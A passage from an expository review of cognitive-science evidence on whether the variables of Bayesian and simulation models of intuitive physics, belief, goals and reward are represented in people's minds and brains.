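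Griffiths et al. (2010) recommend that researchers first identify what a mental ability is for and then look for the psychological and neural processes behind it. Griffiths et al. (2012) add that Bayesian models are a way of generating hypotheses, not a claim that people are optimal or that particular processes happen in their heads. That is a reasonable way to do science, but it means that a model's good fit leaves open whether its variables are in the mind. But even Baker and colleagues' modest claim requires the observer to represent beliefs and desires in some form, because inferences about one have to constrain inferences about the other.

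### Falling towers

Researchers have tested these ideas most thoroughly in intuitive physics. Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013), in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding*, proposed that adults predict what objects will do by running something like a video game's physics engine. To judge whether a tower of blocks will fall, their model goes through four steps:

1. Shift each block slightly at random, because the eye cannot locate it exactly.
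2. Add a small random push, about as strong as a light tap.
3. Calculate how the blocks would move, one short moment at a time.
4. Repeat with new random shifts and pushes, and average the share of blocks that fall.

Thirteen people rated the stability of 60 ten-block towers from 1 to 7, judging each tower six times. Their average ratings correlated at 0.92 with the model's predictions, but at only 0.64 with exact physics, which leaves out the random shifts and pushes. One tower would have stood, but it was so delicately balanced that almost any shift brought it down. People rated it among the least stable, as the model predicted.

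According to a rival account, people learn rules from experience, for example that half-supported things tend to fall. *Object geometry serves humans' intuitive physics of stability* describes this as a long-standing theory in developmental science. Battaglia and colleagues tested a version that predicted ratings from visible features, such as the heights and positions of the blocks. It did worse than the simulation in all their experiments.

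The correlation of 0.92 is between averages, so it does not show that any one person ran many simulations. The researchers estimated from the variation in each person's answers that a judgement rested on about three to seven simulations. *Life and Understanding* questions what even a perfect match would reveal about the brain, since the model is a program built from a library of physics routines.

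### Errors a simulation should not make

Someone who estimates probabilities by counting simulated outcomes cannot make certain mistakes, such as judging "the ball is hit and lands on grass" to be more likely than "the ball lands on grass". If the ball is hit and then lands on grass in 9 of 20 runs, it lands on grass in at least 9 of them.

In *Broken Physics*, Ludwin-Peery et al. (2020) found that people sometimes judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. Sixty people watched clips, less than a second long, of a cannonball flying towards a sphere that was falling near a hole in some grass. On average, they gave a 44.7% chance that the cannonball would hit the sphere and the sphere would then land on the grass. When they saw the same scene again later, they gave a 37.4% chance that the sphere would land on the grass. The error persisted when the researchers repeated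 the experiment with 180 people and other wordings, in case participants had read "and" as "or" or "if", and then with 100 people and different scenes. But *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* reports that the error appears in some new set-ups and not in others.

Bass, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning*, reply that people may simulate only the objects that seem relevant. A question that mentions the cannonball makes people include it, while a question about the sphere alone may not. If s is the probability that they include the cannonball anyway, their estimate for the sphere alone is:

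P(grass) = s × [P(hit) × P(grass | hit) + P(miss) × P(grass | miss)] + (1 − s) × P(grass | miss)

Suppose a hit is 80% likely, and the sphere lands on the grass 70% of the time after a hit and 10% of the time after a miss. Someone who always includes the cannonball correctly estimates a 58% chance of grass and a 56% chance of a hit followed by grass. Someone who includes it half the time estimates a 34% chance of grass, but still a 56% chance of a hit followed by grass.

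This account also predicts that the error should shrink when the sphere starts over the grass on the side nearer the cannonball. The sphere will probably land on the grass without a hit, so leaving out the cannonball does not lower the estimate. Bass and colleagues preregistered their analysis and tested 60 people on 15 scenes. With one fitted value of s, their model reproduced both the size of the error and how it changed between scenes. But they calculated the model's predictions from people's ratings of the separate probabilities. The result is good evidence that people sometimes leave the cannonball out, and weaker evidence that they simulate the rest.

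Other mistakes are harder to explain this way. Ludwin-Peery, Bramley and colleagues (2019), in *Limits on the use of simulation in physical reasoning*, report that people often lose track of which object is which and reverse the order of physical events. A physics engine calculates each object's path from one moment to the next, so it should make neither mistake. Davis, Marcus and colleagues (2021), in *Physics Engines as Cognitive Models of Intuitive Physical Reasoning*, argue that simulation is at most a small part of how people reason about physics.

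### Choosing the tasks and adjusting the model

Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, criticised Bayesian models of the mind more broadly. According to the psychologist Michael Frank's summary in *Response to Marcus & Davis (2013)* (2014), they accuse researchers of picking tasks on which their models do well while ignoring counter-evidence, and of adjusting each model by hand to suit its task.

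In their supplement to the paper, Marcus and Davis apply the tower model unchanged to balance beams, where people often seem to follow simple rules. Someone who goes by weight alone would wrongly say that the beam with 3 kilograms on the left and 2 on the right tips left.

Goodman, Frank and colleagues (2015), including Battaglia and Hamrick, defended the models against both charges in *Relevant and Robust*, but Marcus and Davis were not persuaded. The charge about tasks has some force, because researchers who favour simulation do tend to study scenes that people handle well. *Modeling human intuitions about liquid flow with particle-based simulation* explains that the aim is to understand how people succeed in complex everyday settings, not why they fail in simple ones. That aim is legitimate, but it means the high correlations come from the tasks where simulation is most likely to do well.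 *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience*, a review of the evidence, finds that misconceptions often persist even when people handle real objects.

Battaglia and Tenenbaum have since accepted part of the criticism. *Integrating Heuristic and Simulation-Based Reasoning in Intuitive Physics* (Smith, Battaglia and Tenenbaum, 2023) returns to the balance beam and proposes that people use a simple rule, even a biased one, when it saves enough effort to make up for the lost accuracy. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) also combines simulation with mental shortcuts, because simulation alone does not fully explain what people do in demanding or unfamiliar conditions. A model that can switch between methods fits more of the data, but it is testable only if it specifies in advance when people will switch.

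### New tasks, slower answers and changed masses

The simplest answer to the charge that models are adjusted to fit each task is to set the parameters on one task and keep them for the next. Battaglia and colleagues kept the settings from their first tower experiment and asked ten new people which way each tower would fall. For 89% of the towers, people's average answer was within 45 degrees of the model's. In another experiment, people imagined a bump to a table covered with red and yellow blocks and judged which colour was more likely to fall off. For this task the researchers raised the strength of the model's imagined push to match the bumps people had seen in practice trials. The competing feature-based model needed new weights for every experiment.

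Battaglia and colleagues also removed one variable at a time from their model, to see whether its predictions got worse.

| Judgement | Variable removed | Correlation with it | Correlation without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the tower fall? | Uncertainty | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Which way will it fall? | Uncertainty | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Will a tower of heavy and light blocks fall? | Mass | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Which way will a tower of heavy and light blocks fall? | Mass | 0.78 | 0.41 |
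| Which colour will fall off the table? | Barriers on the table | 0.89 | 0.68 |

If people really simulate, harder predictions should also take them longer. Jessica Hamrick and colleagues (2015) asked people whether a ball bouncing in a box would go through a hole. Their model keeps running simulations until one answer is clearly ahead, so it needs more runs when the ball only just goes in or only just misses. It predicted both people's answers and their response times well. However, almost any process that gathers evidence until it reaches a threshold will slow down on close calls. Eye movements are more specific evidence of simulation, because people judging billiard-ball collisions looked along a path that the ball never took.

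The experiments with heavy and light blocks come closest to changing one variable in a person's mind. The researchers made pairs of towers with identical shapes but changed which blocks were ten times heavier than the others, and marked the heavy ones by colour. The changes in people's ratings within each pair correlated with the model's at 0.73 for whether the tower would fall and 0.50 for the direction of the fall. A model without mass predicts no change within a pair. The colours give a reason to expect a tower to fall only by indicating which blocks are heavy.

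People use mass, but they could do so without simulating, by using a rule such as "towers fall towards the heavier side". *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* allows that rule-based reasoning might be about as flexible as simulation if its rules were general enough. *When it all falls down* describes a mental physics engine that represents mass, hardness and friction, and leaves open whether it works by simulation, rules or both. The evidence that people represent mass is therefore better than the evidence that they simulate.

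### Mass in the brain

In 2016, Jason Fischer and colleagues found regions of the parietal and frontal lobes that were more active when people judged which way a tower would fall than when they judged the colours of its blocks. Sarah Schwettmann, Joshua Tenenbaum and Nancy Kanwisher (2019) then looked for representations of mass in these regions. They scanned people watching films in which an object's behaviour revealed its weight, for example by how it fell into water.

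The researchers used decoding, in which a computer program learns to tell from patterns of brain activity whether a person is seeing a heavy or a light object. They trained the program on one kind of scene and tested it on another, so that it could not succeed just by recognising, for example, the bigger splash that a heavy object makes in water. The program did better than chance, including when the objects differed in material or friction, and when people were attending to colour instead of weight.

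In a related study, R. T. Pramod, Kanwisher and colleagues (2025) found that activity in these regions depends on whether two objects are touching. Activity patterns from scenes in which people saw contact also helped to identify scenes in which contact was about to happen. A simulation would produce this result because it has to represent the next state of the scene before it occurs, but a rule that predicts contact might produce it too.

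Decoding shows that the information is in a brain region, but it doesn't show that the person uses it to reach a judgement. The same parts of the parietal and frontal lobes also become active during many other difficult tasks. But the tower experiments show that people's judgements depend on mass, and the two kinds of evidence together are much stronger than either alone.

### Beliefs, goals and rewards

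In the food-truck study, a model based on simple movement cues predicted people's ratings of the student's beliefs about as well as the full model did. But the cue model needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 for the second. Its predictions about beliefs also fell mostly into two clusters, while people's ratings varied within them. The full model predicted some of that variation, and its predictions for individual animations still correlated with belief ratings at 0.28 after Baker and colleagues controlled for the type of path.

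Better evidence comes from the right temporo-parietal junction, a region above and behind the right ear. Rebecca Saxe and Nancy Kanwisher reported in 2003 that it responds more when people read about someone's false belief than about an outdated photograph. Both the belief and the photograph no longer match the world, but only the belief is in someone's mind. In 2013, Jorie Koster-Hale, Saxe and colleagues found that patterns of activity there differed when people read about intentional and accidental harms. People whose patterns differed more also drew a sharper moral distinction between the two.

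Liane Young and colleagues (2010) also used magnetic pulses to disrupt the region while people judged stories about harm. Participants then judged failed attempts to do harm more leniently, as if the agent's intention counted for less. The samples were small. The region also responds when something unexpected makes people shift their attention, so it may not be specific to thinking about minds. None of these studies shows that the region calculates probabilities as the food-truck model does.

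There is also evidence that the brain represents goals. Antonia Hamilton and Scott Grafton (2006) showed adults films of a hand reaching for one of two objects. A brain region's response usually weakens when something it represents appears again. In one part of the parietal lobe, the response weakened when the hand reached for the same object again, even if it took a different path. Infants made the same distinction between goal and path in Woodward's test.

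Rewards are a harder case. Sven Collette, John O'Doherty and colleagues (2017) had people watch others choose between slot machines that paid out foods, without seeing which food came out. Some players' tastes differed from the observer's, so copying their choices would have been a mistake. A model that inferred the hidden payouts predicted people's learning better than one that imitated the players, and activity in part of the frontal lobe tracked how much the player, rather than the observer, would value each option.

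These results suggest that people track what others prefer, but not necessarily that they assign a number to each outcome, as most models do. It is an open question whether people assign such numbers even when making their own choices. Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad reported in 2006 that some neurons in monkeys' frontal lobes fire in proportion to how much the monkey values a juice, regardless of the type of juice. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that such findings do not establish that the brain calculates economic value, since an animal could learn directly which option to choose.

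### Predicting choices without named variables

Researchers may not need to name any variables if they only want to predict what people do. In 2025, Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues further trained a large language model on more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than almost all the specialised cognitive models they compared it with, which contain variables such as value and uncertainty.

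Critics replied that a model can predict behavior without explaining it. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur could recall strings of 256 digits, while people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with misleading ones and found that Centaur often still gave the answers people had given to the original task. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that did not depend on understanding the question. A model with these faults can still accurately predict the results of ordinary experiments, but it is poor evidence about which variables people use.

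Much smaller networks may be more informative. Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar (2025) trained networks with only one to four hidden units on the choices of people and other animals learning which options were rewarded. These networks often predicted choices better than standard models of the same size, and they were so small that the researchers could see how each choice changed the network's state. Some of the strategies they found did not match any variable in the standard models. Otero Mediero and Bramley had earlier trained a recurrent network, which carries information from one moment to the next, as an alternative to simulation-based models of physical reasoning (*Contrasting RNN-based and simulation-based models of human physical parameter inference*).

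A network without named variables might still contain them in another form. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that one kind of network must do so under certain conditions. The network is trained to represent two views of the same scene similarly, while keeping its representations distributed in a bell curve. If the world's hidden variables also follow bell curves, are independent of one another, and change between views by simple random steps, the network recovers all of them, apart from a possible rotation or reflection.

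With two variables, mass and speed, a rotated network might hold the quantities A and B, measured from the average in standard units:

A = 0.6 × mass + 0.8 × speed

B = −0.8 × mass + 0.6 × speed

Neither A nor B is mass, but 0.6 × A − 0.8 × B is exactly mass. Someone who inspected the network one unit at a time would wrongly conclude that it had no variable for mass. The same could be true of a brain, so researchers decode from patterns across a whole region.

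The proof covers few of the variables that people care about. Klindt and colleagues also show that, among worlds of this kind, the guarantee holds only when the variables follow bell curves. A goal is often a choice between two things, and a person's beliefs depend on what they have seen, so goals and beliefs break the proof's conditions. Networks may still learn them, but the proof does not guarantee it.

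### How strong the case is for each variable

The evidence is strongest for mass. People's judgements change when only mass changes, a model that includes mass predicts new tasks better than one that doesn't, and mass can be decoded from brain activity across very different scenes. It is less certain whether people simulate the physics of falling objects. The best current guess is that they sometimes do, for a few objects over a short time.

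Infants and adults respond when the goal of a movement changes but the movement stays the same, and adults' brains respond too. It is still unclear whether people infer a goal by imagining how someone would plan to reach it, or by applying rules such as "people want what they go out of their way to get".

There is good evidence that adults represent what another person believes separately from what is true, and some evidence that disrupting one brain region weakens the effect of that person's beliefs on adults' moral judgements. The evidence that adults infer beliefs by calculating probabilities is much weaker.

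The case that a model's variables are in the mind is weakest for rewards. People clearly represent that someone prefers crackers to cookies, but a single scale of reward that covers crackers, friendship and a grandfather's watch may exist only in the models. Different scales could also fit the same behaviour. A helper can reasonably ask whether a man would still want his grandfather's watch if its history were different, but should be cautious about treating a number fitted to his choices as something he has in mind.
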